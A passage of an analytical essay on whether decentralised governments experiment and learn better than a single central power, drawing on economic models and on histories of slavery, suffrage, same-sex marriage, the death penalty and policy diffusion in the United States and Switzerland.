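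Take the numbers in the paper's own illustration, with a gain of 1, a loss of 2 and equal weight on both periods, and suppose that a success works equally well everywhere. If an experiment has a 40 per cent chance of success, the district that runs it expects to lose 0.8 in the first period and to gain 0.4 in the second. No district will run it alone. The three districts together expect to gain 1.2 in the second period, so the experiment is worth running. Applying the model's conditions to other chances of success gives these numbers of experiments:

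| Chance of success | Separate districts | Best for all three | Elected centre, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The separate districts run too few experiments in three of the four cases, and the centre runs too many in two. At 30 per cent, an experiment does more harm than good overall, but a candidate can still win by promising to run one in a single district for the benefit of the other two. Cai and Treisman call the voters of that district guinea pigs. The same electoral incentives sometimes lead the centre to run too few experiments, because candidates keep a district from experimenting so that it can benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. Even so, the centre in their main model never runs fewer experiments than the separate districts would.

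The difference grows with the number of units. As a federation adds members, each one becomes less likely to experiment, and the expected number of experiments levels off, while the total under a central government keeps rising. With 1,001 units, an elected central government would experiment in at least 500 of them, whether or not that many experiments were useful.

A centre can also coordinate experiments. Separate governments may all choose the most promising policy and never test the others, although Strumpf's regions spread out across policies in a similar situation. To learn how speed limits affect accidents, a centre can space the limits evenly across the range, while uncoordinated governments may bunch around a few values. Publicising the results is also cheaper for one central office than for hundreds of local ones. Cai and Treisman quote Mill on this point: "Power may be localized,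 but knowledge, to be most useful, must be centralized".

They support their theory with the history of social insurance. Of the 30 countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the United States was 23rd to pass a national law on pensions or on benefits for disability and survivors. Counting the first state laws would raise it only to about 18th. It was last for sickness and maternity benefits. Saskatchewan, the province Canadians often credit with pioneering public health insurance in the 1940s, had the chance to go first partly because federalism had blocked a national program. The federal government had tried to introduce public health insurance during the Depression, but the country's highest constitutional tribunal ruled that the matter belonged to the provinces.

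These cases show that a federation can be slow to adopt a policy, but not that federalism caused the delay. Germany was a federation when it introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883, before nearly every other country. Slow adoption also does not imply a shortage of experiments, since a country may try a policy in several places and decide against it.

In Cai and Treisman's model, the central government experiments because it needs votes, and competing candidates have to offer voters the benefits of discovery. A singleton that held no elections would lack this motive. It might experiment out of benevolence or curiosity, or it might not experiment at all. The model leaves out two familiar advantages of local government: better knowledge of local conditions and less distance between those who give orders and those who carry them out.

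### Experiments that are no use to the neighbours

Besides how many experiments units run, it matters whether they try policies that would help anyone else. Callander and Harstad (2013) take up this question in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2015. They write that Brandeis was right that a state's experiment may carry no risk for the rest of the country, but that it may carry no benefit either.

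Two units in their model want somewhat different policies. For example, one might prefer a health reform that redistributes more, and the other a reform that relies more on markets. Each unit chooses a policy, then decides whether to pay for a trial that may improve it. After both see the results, each keeps its own policy or switches to the other's. A unit is worse off the further its final policy is from the one it wants.

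For their joint benefit, both units should try policies a little closer to each other's preferences than they would like, so that each could accept the other's policy if it succeeded. Units acting separately often do the opposite. If one unit's policy would suit its neighbour, the neighbour can skip its own trial and wait for the result. The first unit can discourage this by choosing a policy the neighbour dislikes, and the neighbour can do the same. Both then run trials, but of policies that neither much wants. They would be better off if they agreed to stop choosing policies this way, but neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

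The distortion can be large. In the paper's numerical example, a trial costs 0.25, succeeds a third of the time and is worth 1 if it succeeds. A unit's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between a policy and the one it wants. If the two units want policies 0.3 apart, the best arrangement for both would have them try policies within 0.17 of each other. When they choose separately, they try policies 0.83 apart.

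Callander and Harstad then add a centre that waits until the trials are over and imposes one policy on both units, preferring a success to a failure. They compare this to a tournament in which the loser has to live with the winner's policy. Each unit therefore has a reason to run a trial, and to improve its chance of winning, it moves its policy towards the middle, where the national majority is likely to be. In the example the policies move to 0.56 apart, which is still further apart than the policies the units would like best. Each unit's expected net gain rises from about 0.18 to 0.21, compared with a best possible figure of 0.29.

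Imposing a common policy can help only under narrow conditions. With two units, a trial must be more likely to fail than to succeed, because otherwise the centre too often forces a unit to give up a policy that works. With ten units, the chance of success must be below one in ten, and a world of several hundred units would almost never meet the condition. Callander and Harstad also describe a better remedy, in which a unit that copies a successful policy pays the unit that developed it. If the payment is set correctly, separate units choose the policies that are best for everyone without harmonisation.

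The model also gives a reason to keep units somewhat different. Identical units would find it easiest to learn from one another, but they would also find it easiest to wait for others to run trials. If trials require few enough resources, units with moderately different aims do better than identical ones. This supports moderate designed diversity, since units that differ too much learn nothing useful from each other.

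A singleton would need the tournament less than most governments do. Callander and Harstad deliberately give their centre little power, and say that a benevolent and powerful one could simply order the right trials. But they also expect little further experimentation once the centre has settled on a common policy. They suggest that it will return control of the policy to the units when conditions change, as the United States did with welfare in the 1990s after the federal government seemed to have run out of ideas. For that to happen, the centre must notice that it has run out of ideas and be willing to give up power. A singleton could not notice its failure by seeing a foreign government do better.

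### Massachusetts and the federal health law

Callander's real-world example of the tournament is the Affordable Care Act, which President Obama signed on 23 March 2010. Andrews (2015) quotes his view that it is the biggest recent example of state innovation becoming national policy. The act had much in common with the reform Massachusetts passed in 2006 under Governor Mitt Romney. According to Brookings (2016), the Massachusetts reform extended insurance to more than 300,000 people and brought coverage above 98 per cent, by far the highest rate in the country.

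The case fits Brandeis's argument well, because one state tried something ambitious without risk to the rest of the country, and national politicians used what it had learned. Tournament theory explains it less well. A tournament affects what a state does only if the state expects the centre to choose a winner later, and Andrews notes that states usually make no commitment in advance to adopt the most successful policy. Massachusetts had more immediate reasons to act. It was building on earlier expansions of coverage, and it stood to lose several hundred million dollars in federal health funding unless it changed how it spent the money. Its plan was moderate enough for national use, as the theory predicts, but a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature would have had to compromise anyway.

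Some losing states also resisted the winner's policy. Jones (2017) describes how Idaho's legislature passed a bill in early 2010, while Congress was still debating the federal law, to limit the power of state agencies to carry it out. In 2012 the Supreme Court allowed states to refuse the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and many did so for years. Gluck and Huberfeld (2018), in *The New Health Care Federalism on the Ground*, point out that this expansion was one of the law's two main pillars, which were also its most state-centred parts. Because losing states could opt out of the expansion, this case does not fit the tournament in the model.

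Free-riding also doesn't explain why other states did not copy Massachusetts's health reform between 2006 and 2010. States waiting for another state to test the reform could have adopted it once the results came in. The Incidental Economist's *Federalism and National Health Reform, Part 1* asks why reformers pursued a national law instead of repeating their success state by state. One likely reason is that many states did not consider the reform a success. It greatly increased coverage, but its designers had not meant it to control rising costs, and conservatives objected to requiring people to buy insurance. Better information about Massachusetts would not have settled that disagreement.

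### Who chooses the trials, and who judges them

The models give little reason to think that a single supreme power would run too few experiments. A singleton that could vary policy from place to place could run more experiments than independent units would, test a wider range of possibilities and publish the results to everyone. If it preferred to leave experiments to its units, it could fund them. The case for giving units real autonomy therefore has to rest on who chooses the experiments and who decides whether they have worked.

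In all these models, governments can recognise a success. That is realistic for some subjects, such as soil conservation. Wiseman and Owen describe how the US Department of Agriculture responded to the dust storms that stripped topsoil from American farms. It built research stations in rural areas and tested soil conservation methods, varying them by region. The programme eventually produced hundreds of scientific papers. Farmers and officials could agree that the goal was to keep soil in the fields. A centre can choose and judge experiments of this kind without much harm to anyone's independence.

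Oklahoma's ice law, by contrast, might have succeeded for the established ice companies and failed for Liebmann and his customers, and no measurement could have shown whose interests should count for more. The judges stopped the experiment without waiting for results because they thought it wrong in principle. Sometimes that is the right decision. Cai and Treisman quote Chief Justice William Taft, who wrote in 1921 that the Constitution was meant to "prevent experimentation with the fundamental rights of the individual". Without that minimum protection, a unit could call almost any abuse an experiment.

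A centre that chooses every experiment goes much further than a floor requires, and it will tend to test policies it can already imagine adopting. Cai and Treisman argue that little is lost if national majorities block local policies they find offensive, because a policy that most people abhor would be unlikely to spread even if it worked. Their argument depends on opinion staying the same while the experiment runs. But people who are sure that a reform will bring disaster may change their minds after watching their neighbours live with it for ten years.

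Consent also matters. When a state's voters choose an experiment, most of those who will suffer if it fails had a say in the decision. The residents of a district that a distant government picks as a test site may have had none. In Cai and Treisman's model, that government might pick them precisely because it does not need their votes. A singleton could ask for volunteers and compensate them, which would give its units a share in choosing experiments.

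The power to judge is harder to share. East Germany's leaders chose which industrial techniques to back and kept the national accounts secret, so few people inside the country could show how badly they had chosen. A unit with real autonomy can try something the centre considers pointless or wrong, keep it going after the centre would have stopped it, and publish its own account of the results.

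## States, provinces and cantons as pioneers and holdouts of moral reform

The legal power that lets a state, province or canton try reforms its national government considers wrong also lets it keep existing practices that government condemns. In the United States and Switzerland, some states and cantons acted on slavery, women's suffrage, same-sex marriage and the death penalty decades before their national governments would have, while others held out long after most people in the country had changed their minds.

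### Slavery before the Civil War

Vermont's constitution of July 1777 forbade anyone to hold men over 21 or women over 18 as slaves. Vermont could do this because it had no higher government. It had declared itself independent of both Britain and New York, and it did not join the United States until 1791. It had few slaves to free, and some owners ignored the ban.

Pennsylvania set the more influential example. Quakers in Germantown wrote the first protest against slavery in England's American colonies in 1688, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*. Benjamin Lay and other Pennsylvania Quakers continued to argue against slavery, and in 1775 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting resolved to disown members who would not free their slaves. The state assembly passed its abolition act on 1 March 1780, by 34 votes to 21. Pennsylvania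 had fairly little to lose from the reform, because slaves had never made up more than about 5 per cent of its population, compared with about half of Virginia's.

Pennsylvania's Gradual Abolition Act of 1780 freed almost nobody at once. Owners could keep the slaves they already had if they registered them, and children born to enslaved mothers after 1780 had to serve until they were 28. In 1781 conservative assemblymen tried to repeal the act and failed. The number of slaves in the state fell from 3,737 in 1790 to 795 in 1810 and 64 in 1840. According to the University of Wisconsin's *The Pennsylvania Gradual Abolition Act, 1780*, the act became a model for most other northern states. The Schlager Group's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* counts four states and a Canadian province among those that followed it. By 1804 every northern state had ended slavery or begun to.

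Pennsylvania's legislators were careful not to free slaves owned by people from other states. Their abolition act let members of Congress bring domestic slaves into the state and let other visitors keep theirs there for up to six months. It also gave no "Relief or Shelter" to runaways, so a woman who escaped from Maryland to Philadelphia was still legally a slave.

No state south of Pennsylvania followed the northern states in abolishing slavery before the Civil War. Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation in 1831 and 1832 and rejected it. The number of slaves in the country rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

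### The Fugitive Slave Act

The United States Constitution required states to return escaped slaves, but some northern states eventually made this difficult. Pennsylvania had once refused shelter to runaways, but in 1826 it passed a law that made owners prove their claims before a judge. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), but it also indicated that state officers did not have to help catch escaped slaves. Several states then forbade their officers to help.

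The U.S. Congress answered with the *Fugitive Slave Act* of 18 September 1850. Federal commissioners would hear owners' claims summarily, without a jury, and could not admit the accused person's testimony. A commissioner earned ten dollars if he sent the person south and five if he did not. A marshal who refused to carry out a warrant faced a fine of 1,000 dollars. If a prisoner escaped from custody, the marshal owed the owner the slave's full value, even if he had done nothing to help. Anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 dollars and another 1,000 in damages for each person lost. The act also commanded "all good citizens" to "aid and assist" in enforcing it.

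The act also let an owner obtain a record from a court in his home state declaring that a named person was his slave and had escaped. Commissioners in every other state had to treat this record as conclusive on both points, so a South Carolina court could in effect decide the status of a person in Vermont. If the owner feared a rescue, the federal Treasury paid for guards.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 is the hardest case in American history for anyone who trusts a strong centre to raise moral standards. It imposed a uniform rule that made free states serve slavery. Much of the resistance came from the states. Vermont passed a law in 1850 to give accused fugitives a hearing in its own courts. In Wisconsin, a crowd broke Joshua Glover, a fugitive from Missouri, out of a Milwaukee jail in 1854, and the state supreme court then declared the federal act unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court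 overruled the state court in 1859. South Carolina's leaders had been content with central power when it favoured them, and when the state seceded in December 1860, its convention complained at length that northern states were not returning fugitives.

Thousands of fugitives escaped the act altogether by crossing into Canada. Under a singleton they would have had nowhere to go.

Kentucky and Delaware stayed in the Union during the Civil War and kept slavery until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it nationwide at the end of 1865. By then the war had killed at least 620,000 soldiers. In Britain, Parliament had legislated in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, over the objections of the colonial assemblies in the West Indies. A central government can overrule holdouts more easily if they don't help to run it, and the West Indian assemblies had no seats in Parliament, while the American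 slave states had almost half the Senate. This difference weakens the comparison as evidence for central power.

### Jim Crow

After the war, Congress and the states raised the floor by adding two more amendments, which promised black Americans equal protection of the laws and forbade racial discrimination in voting. Federal troops enforced them in the South for several years, but after 1877 the federal government largely stopped trying. Southern states then built the system known as Jim Crow, which segregated public life by race and took the vote from nearly all black citizens.

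Mississippi's 1890 constitution restricted black voting through a poll tax and a literacy test that officials could apply as they pleased. Over the next two decades the other southern states adopted similar measures. In Louisiana the number of black registered voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Brandeis's image of a state as a laboratory fits this history uncomfortably well, because Mississippi tried something new and its neighbours copied it once they saw that it worked.

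Jim Crow is the hardest case for autonomy because it blocked the usual ways of correcting a bad government. Black southerners could not vote out the governments that oppressed them, and those who protested risked lynching. They could leave, and about six million did between 1910 and 1970, but the system outlasted most of that migration. In *Boundary Control* (2012), the political scientist Edward Gibson describes how the rulers of such regions keep conflicts local while they build influence in national politics. Southern senators used such influence to block federal laws against lynching for decades. William Riker, a leading theorist of federalism, concluded in 1964 that an American who disapproved of racism ought to disapprove of federalism.

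For much of the period, the centre probably would not have done better, though Riker assumed it would have. The Supreme Court approved segregation in 1896, and Woodrow Wilson's administration segregated federal offices in 1913. A national government with full control of race relations in 1900 might have spread Jim Crow to the North. Because it lacked that control, Black migrants to Chicago and Detroit could vote, and northern politicians came to need their support.

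Even so, the federal government ended the system. The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. In Mississippi the share of eligible black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent in 1964 to about 60 per cent in 1967. Comparison with other states had produced no similar change in the previous three-quarters of a century.

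Foreign rivalry also helped end segregation. Mary Dudziak, a legal historian, shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that American officials worried that segregation was hurting the country's reputation while it competed with the Soviet Union for allies. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 1952 that racial discrimination supplied material for communist propaganda. A singleton would have no rivals and so would not face this pressure.

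### Women's suffrage in the United States

The all-male legislature of Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in December 1869, partly in the hope of attracting women settlers. A territory had less autonomy than a state because Congress could overrule it. Women in Utah Territory gained the vote in 1870, but Congress took it away in 1887 as part of a campaign against Mormon polygamy. They regained it when Utah became a state in 1896. Wyoming's women kept the vote. Some congressmen opposed admitting Wyoming as a state because women voted there, but the House approved its admission in 1890 by 139 votes to 127.

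Colorado and Idaho gave women the vote in the 1890s. Then no state did so for fourteen years, until Washington in 1910, followed by California in 1911. Campaigners elsewhere cited the western states as proof that women could vote without harm to families or public order. Opponents replied that results in thinly settled states proved little about what would happen in New York.

The western states probably helped more by supplying votes. From 1916 the suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt used the states where women already voted to press Congress for a constitutional amendment. Montana elected a woman, Jeannette Rankin, to the House that year. New York, which had 43 House seats, adopted women's suffrage in November 1917. Two months later the House passed the amendment by 274 votes to 136, barely the two-thirds it needed.

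Fifteen states had given women full voting rights when Congress sent the Nineteenth Amendment to the states in 1919. Most southern states refused to ratify it, but Tennessee supplied the deciding ratification in August 1920, and the holdouts had to comply. Mississippi did not ratify until 1984. Most black women in the South could not exercise their right to vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, 96 years after Wyoming Territory gave women the vote.

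### Women's suffrage in Switzerland

Swiss women first demanded the vote in Zurich in 1868. Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn't always promote equality* (2026) describes the obstacle they faced as a system in which existing voters decided by referendum whether to share the right. In 1929 campaigners submitted a petition with 249,237 signatures, more than two-thirds of them from women, but the Swiss Parliament's *Women suffrage* records that nothing came of it. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2022) count about sixty cantonal and two federal votes on women's suffrage between 1919 and 1971.

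The courts did not help Swiss women gain political rights. The Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* lists appeals that the Federal Supreme Court rejected in 1923 and 1928, and another brought in 1956 by 1,414 women from French-speaking Switzerland. The judges held that only the legislature and the voters could grant these rights.

On 1 February 1959 the men of Switzerland rejected women's suffrage by about two to one. But majorities in Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva had voted for it, and IamExpat's *Over 100 years of struggle* explains that this convinced the authorities there to let women vote in cantonal and local elections in 1959 and 1960. Women could lose these rights by moving to another canton. In 1963 the Federal Supreme Court refused to let women from these cantons vote in Zurich after they married and moved there.

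The federal government then came under outside pressure. In 1968 it planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage, but women's organisations protested and the Council of Europe refused the exception. A second referendum passed in February 1971. Four cantons gave women the cantonal vote on the same day, and ten more had done so by the end of 1972, according to Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017).

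That left the two small half-cantons of Appenzell. Innerrhoden's voters rejected women's suffrage again in 1982, and in 1984 Ausserrhoden's voters rejected even a proposal to let women take part in a single ballot on the question. Faessler (1985), who came from Innerrhoden, wrote that all of Switzerland had been shaking its head in disbelief for years. Ausserrhoden narrowly approved women's suffrage in April 1989. The Landsgemeinde of Innerrhoden, the open-air assembly at which the canton's citizens vote, rejected it again in 1990.

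Women and men from Innerrhoden then sued. The 1971 federal suffrage amendment had expressly left cantonal elections to cantonal law. But on 27 November 1990 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the clause on the equality of men and women, added to the Swiss constitution in 1981, now prevailed. The court noted that Innerrhoden had already had nine years to comply, and its ruling took effect at once.

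The day before the court's ruling, Innerrhoden's parliament voted unanimously to urge the assembly, the Landsgemeinde, to accept women's suffrage, according to the Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden's own history. The canton might therefore have reformed itself within months, though the assembly had rejected women's suffrage often enough to make that doubtful. In 1991 women attended the Landsgemeinde for the first time and joined the men in rejecting a proposal to abolish it. The court had ended the injustice of excluding women, and the unusual institution that had defended their exclusion survived.

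Switzerland's direct democracy may have slowed the adoption of women's suffrage. *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy* (2017) analyses referendums in which men voted on women's suffrage, and finds results consistent with two opposing effects. Direct democracy made men more willing to enfranchise women, but it also meant they gave up more power by doing so, because they voted on laws as well as candidates.

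### Same-sex marriage

In November 2003 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled that the state's constitution entitled same-sex couples to marry, and the first weddings took place in May 2004. The federal Supreme Court could not reverse the decision, because state courts have the last word on their own constitutions. But under a law Congress had passed in 1996, the federal government did not recognise same-sex marriages, and other states did not have to. Massachusetts also enforced a 1913 law that stopped couples from marrying there if their home state would not accept the marriage. Until it repealed that law in 2008, Massachusetts, like Pennsylvania in 1780, largely confined its reform to its own residents.

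Opponents used the example as a warning. Thirteen states banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions in 2004 alone. Supporters won in Connecticut, Iowa, Vermont and New York over the next seven years, and in November 2012 they won popular votes in Maine, Maryland and Washington.

Movement between states ended the arrangement under which each state decided whether to allow same-sex marriage. John Arthur of Ohio was dying when he and James Obergefell flew to Maryland in 2013 and married on the plane. Ohio would not name Obergefell as the surviving spouse on Arthur's death certificate. His case and several others reached the Supreme Court, which ruled five to four in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that every state must allow and recognise same-sex marriage. Thirteen states still banned it at the time. Most of the rest allowed it, many only because federal judges had recently ordered them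 to.

### The death penalty

American abolitionists had campaigned against hanging since 1787, mostly in the East, but they won first in Michigan. *Michigan and Capital Punishment* (Wanger, 2002) traces support for abolition there to a distressing execution in Detroit in 1830 and to news that Canadian authorities had hanged an innocent man just across the river. In 1846, during a general revision of the state's laws, the Senate seems to have held up the whole criminal code until the House agreed to replace death with life imprisonment for murder. The law took effect on 1 March 1847. Wisconsin followed in 1853 after another disturbing hanging, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*.

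The reformer John Bright cited Michigan's example in the British House of Commons in 1864, quoting Austin Blair, one of the leaders of the state's abolition campaign. Prison officials also published letters saying that murder had not increased. But within Michigan, one or other house of the legislature voted eight times between 1900 and 1956 to restore the death penalty, and in 1931 only a referendum prevented its return. A convention later wrote the ban into the state constitution of 1964. Wanger drafted that clause, so he is hardly a neutral historian, but the votes show that Michigan came close to restoring the death penalty.

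In *Why Does the United States Have Capital Punishment?*, the sociologist David Garland calculated around 2010 that 25 states had abolished the death penalty at some point and that ten of them had later brought it back. He argues that the United States, which once led the abolition movement, now lags partly because Congress has no power to abolish the penalty for the states. Nationwide repeal would take 52 separate acts, one for each state, the federal government and the military. In Europe, national governments abolished the penalty for their whole countries, often against public opinion, and even France had done so by 1981. In *Peculiar Institution*, Garland adds that American elites have also been unwilling to end a punishment that local majorities support.

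The Supreme Court came close to abolishing the death penalty in 1972, when it ruled that the way states then administered it was unconstitutional. Thirty-five states passed new death penalty laws, and in 1976 the Court accepted the revised procedures.

In 2026, the Death Penalty Information Center's *State by State* lists 23 states without the death penalty and 27 with it. In 2015, the Center's *States With and Without the Death Penalty* counted 19 without it. Five states have joined that group since then, and Nebraska left it when its voters restored the penalty in 2016. Not every state with the penalty uses it. According to the Center's *Executions Overview* (2026), 33 of the 50 states have either abolished the penalty or executed nobody for at least ten years. Yet *States' death penalty policies are heading in sharply different directions* (Watford, 2025) reported that states had executed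 41 people by early November 2025, the most in any year since 2012.

California shows that voters and leaders within a single unit may disagree about a reform. Its voters chose to keep the death penalty in 2012 and 2016, but its governor, Gavin Newsom, suspended executions in 2019. On 5 November 2026 he said he would commute all 548 of the state's death sentences to life imprisonment, the Associated Press reported in *California Gov. Newsom says he will commute all death sentences in state* (2026). The state supreme court must approve 382 of the commutations, and the death penalty would remain in state law.

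### The lags, and who paid for them

| Reform | First unit to act | Last holdouts | Lag | What ended the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery, United States | Vermont, 1777 | Kentucky and Delaware, 1865 | 88 years | Civil war and a constitutional amendment |
| Women's suffrage, United States | Wyoming, 1869 | Mostly southern and eastern states, 1920 | 51 years | A constitutional amendment |
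| Women's suffrage, Switzerland | Vaud, 1959 | Appenzell Innerrhoden, 1990 | 31 years | The Federal Supreme Court |
| Same-sex marriage, United States | Massachusetts, 2004 | Thirteen states, 2015 | 11 years | The U.S. Supreme Court |
| Abolition of the death penalty, United States | Michigan, 1847 | 27 states in 2026 | 179 years so far | Nothing yet |

In each completed case, central authority ended the last resistance. A state that pioneers one reform can hold out against another. Michigan was among the thirteen states that banned same-sex marriage until 2015, and Wyoming still has the death penalty.

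Autonomy let the first cantons adopt women's suffrage sooner and the last delay it longer. If Switzerland had decided everything nationally, and the national votes had gone the same way, women in Vaud would have waited until 1971, twelve years longer than they did, while women in Innerrhoden would have voted in cantonal matters about twenty years sooner. Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva together had over 800,000 inhabitants and the two Appenzells had about 60,000, so by this crude reckoning autonomy did more good than harm.

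In the United States, state autonomy let northern states free their slaves, but it also protected slavery in the South, which held more than 600,000 slaves in 1790, compared with about 40,000 in the North. A national decision would not necessarily have been better, since a national government in the 1780s would almost certainly not have chosen abolition.

### Did the pioneers speed up national reform?

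An early adopter may cause later adoptions, or it may just be the first to respond to changes happening everywhere. Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote when they faced strong competition and expected to gain from women's votes. If she is right, Wyoming's example mattered less to other legislators than their own electoral prospects. But the western states also changed those prospects by giving women the vote, since a congressman with women among his voters had a reason to support the federal amendment.

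The Swiss results offer a rough test of whether living with women voters won men over. If it did, support should have grown faster in the pioneer cantons than elsewhere. In 1959 about 51 per cent of voters in Vaud, 52 per cent in Neuchâtel and 60 per cent in Geneva voted yes. By 1971 the figures were 84, 82 and 91 per cent, according to Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). These gains of 30 to 33 points were similar to the national rise of about 33 points. Direct experience seems to have made no extra difference, but men in other cantons could also see what was happening in Geneva, and a canton that starts at 60 per cent has less room to rise.

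The evidence for an effect is better on same-sex marriage. A 2019 study by Ofosu and colleagues, using about a million responses to tests and questions on attitudes to gay people, found that bias was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage and fell about twice as fast afterwards. In states that never legalised it themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court's decision. States that chose the reform differed from those that had it imposed on them, so the study cannot prove that local choice caused the different trends. It does suggest that a centre provokes a backlash when it overrules a unit, even when it is right to do so. The legal historian Michael Klarman, in *From the Closet to the Altar* (2013), documents the backlash against early court victories but judges that the lawsuits probably advanced the cause overall.

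### Pioneers of causes that lost

All of these histories except that of the death penalty end with the reform succeeding, which biases the sample. People remember Wyoming as a pioneer because women's suffrage eventually won nationwide. New Jersey let women with enough property vote from 1776 but took the right away in 1807, and few accounts of the movement start there. If they did, the American lag would be 144 years, from 1776 to 1920.

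Some pioneering states spread policies that most people now find appalling. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit to have children. About thirty states followed, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's version in 1927 by eight votes to one, with Brandeis in the majority. German officials drew on an American model law when they wrote their own sterilisation law in 1933. Many educated people at the time regarded sterilisation as a humane and scientific reform. The states that refused to adopt it seemed backward, but their refusal protected their residents from being sterilised under such laws.

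Prohibition spread in almost the same way as women's suffrage. Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851, other states copied it, and a constitutional amendment imposed the ban on the whole country from 1920. Maryland never passed its own enforcement law and New York repealed its law in 1923, which left enforcement in both states to a small federal force that could not do the job. The country repealed national prohibition in 1933 but let each state decide for itself, and Mississippi kept its ban until 1966.

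## Whether jurisdictions learn from one another's results

The spread of a policy does not prove that it works, as sterilisation laws and Prohibition show. Variety corrects errors only if governments notice which policies succeed elsewhere, adopt those and drop the failures.

Political scientists call the spread of policies from one government to another "diffusion". Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, distinguish learning, competition and emulation, of which only learning depends on how well a policy works. Policymakers learn when the success or failure of a policy elsewhere changes what they do. They compete when they respond to a rival for the same resources, for instance by cutting a business tax because a neighbour has cut its own. They emulate when they adopt a policy because it has come to seem appropriate.

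### Similar laws without any learning

Neighbouring states may also ban smoking in restaurants within a few years of one another because their legislators have read the same medical research. Braun and Gilardi (2006) note that such a run of adoptions can come from fully independent decisions.

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) model governments that care about a policy's ideological position, which everyone knows, and its quality, which nobody knows until a government tries it. A government that tries a new policy in the first of two periods can keep or drop it in the second. Volden and his co-authors solve the model first for governments that learn only from their own trials, then for governments that also see one another's results.

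An example shows why these two situations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a new policy is equally likely to turn out 5 points better or 5 points worse than the old one. Government A likes the policy's ideology by 6 points, B dislikes it by 1 and C dislikes it by 3. If each learns only from its own trials, A adopts the policy and keeps it even if it works badly. B tries it too, because it expects to lose 1 point at first but has an even chance of gaining 4 later. C declines, because it would expect to lose 3 points at first for an even chance of gaining 2. Several governments like B would adopt the policy together, keep it if it worked and drop it if it failed, so they would seem to be learning from one another even though each used only its own results.

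If the governments can see one another's results, B avoids the risk by waiting to see what happens to A, and C will also adopt the policy if it succeeds. The best sign of learning is therefore a government like C adopting a policy it dislikes after others have shown that it works. To identify such a government, researchers must know how much each one dislikes the policy, which they can seldom measure precisely.

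Volden and colleagues concluded that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that learn only from their own experience. Gilardi (2010) thought their assessment might be "excessively gloomy", but he agreed that learning had been hard to demonstrate. It is even harder to demonstrate among governments of the same party. Pereira points out in *How Do Public Officials Learn about Policy?* that these governments often answer to voters with similar interests, so they may try the same solution at the same time without consulting each other.

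Christian Adam used a computer simulation to look for a better test. He found that clusters of similar policies can mislead researchers, and that policy changes under stable political conditions are a safer sign of diffusion. A government whose politics have not changed has fewer domestic reasons to change its policies.

### From neighbours to fellow partisans

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) assembled data on 602 state policies that spread between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from abortion to bicycle helmets. They took 549 from a database built by political scientists and 53 from economists' working papers. For each year, they estimated how a state's likelihood of adopting a policy it lacked depended on which of the other 47 mainland states already had it.

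DellaVigna and Kim's measure of similarity compares the pattern of earlier adoptions with chance. If 16 other states have a policy, about five of them would be among the 15 nearest to the state in question by chance, and that pattern scores close to 0. If ten of the 16 are among the nearest, the score is almost 1. They calculated scores in the same way for states with similar populations and economies, similar presidential votes, and the same party in control. The table gives the weight of each score in predicting adoption.

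| Adoption by states similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of the state | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

In the 2010s, a state had about a 5 per cent chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. For a state governed by one party, a party-control score of 1 instead of 0 would raise that chance to about 9 per cent if nothing else changed. In states where the parties shared power, adoption by other divided states did not make them more likely to adopt the policy.

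The influence of location could reflect learning, competition or shared conditions, and DellaVigna and Kim do not claim to separate them. Their evidence about party is stronger. When they added surveys of voters' opinions and figures on migration between states, the weight on presidential voting for 2000 to 2020 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the weight on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They infer that parties are driving the change more than voters are.

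They also studied 118 times between 1990 and 2020 when a party won full control of a state government it had previously shared. Over the next four years, the state's annual chance of adopting policies that leaned that party's way rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with policies that leaned the other way. The state did not adopt neutral policies any faster. The 141 similar changes between 1950 and 1989 had no partisan effect.

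Partisanship can lead states to refuse a programme that would benefit their residents, as happened with Medicaid. Under the 2010 health law, the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 per cent afterwards. Many Republican states still refused the expansion, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, with a smaller federal subsidy, nearly every state joined within four years, and their politics did not predict when they joined.

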